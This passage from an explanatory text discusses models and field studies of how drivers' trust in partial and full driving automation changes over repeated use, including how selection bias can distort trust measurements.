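Dynamic models predict this fast rise and plateau. In the Beta model, if a driver starts with α at 3 and β at 2, and each drive adds 3 to α, trust rises from 0.60 to 0.90 over the first five drives and only to 0.94 over the next five. Lee and Moray's equation also produces this shape, so the curve supports the idea that trust carries over from one drive to the next but does not favour either equation. In Hoff and Bashir's model, the rise counts as dynamic learned trust, but the model does not predict that it will take five drives.

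Beggiato and colleagues also asked what the drivers thought the system could do. Drivers tended to forget limitations they did not encounter. A driver could therefore finish the study with steady trust but a worse idea of when to take over. Neither a single trust rating nor an equation that counts only successes and failures would reveal this. Occasional reminders of the forgotten limitations might help more than another 100 kilometres of uneventful driving.

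The schedule of drives may have made the curve smoother than it would be in everyday use. A driver who dislikes the system would normally stop using it, but people in a study come back for the next drive. The 15 drivers had also agreed to try the technology for two months, which a deeply suspicious driver might not do.

The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* describes a study closer to everyday use, in which people drove cars with partial automation for six to eight weeks. This automation steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Cameras recorded the drivers continuously, and they answered periodic surveys about their trust. They completed the same experimental session before and after this period. Their reactions in a detection task suggested that the automation increased their workload, so researchers cannot assume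 that people use automation to save effort. Combining video with repeated ratings could help show whether a driver who takes over more often trusts the car less or is on a more demanding road.

Video alone can show changes in drivers' reliance on automation. In four-week trials of a Volvo S90 with steering and speed automation, researchers looked for drivers who had both hands off the wheel or were doing something else, such as using a phone. In the second two weeks, drivers were more likely to do these things with the automation than in manual driving. Each of the three groups had only nine or ten drivers. The result fits Lee and See's expectation that people monitor a machine less as they come to trust it, but boredom could have the same effect, and the video did not measure trust.

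A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot take over the driving, so reliance shows mainly in whether they book another ride. This makes selection bias a bigger problem than in a study with scheduled drives. Suppose ten people try the service, five with trust at 0.90 and five at 0.50. If the second five never ride again, average trust among passengers rises from 0.70 to 0.90 although nobody has changed their mind. To find out whether trust had grown, a researcher would have to keep questioning the people who stopped riding, and include some who refused the first ride.
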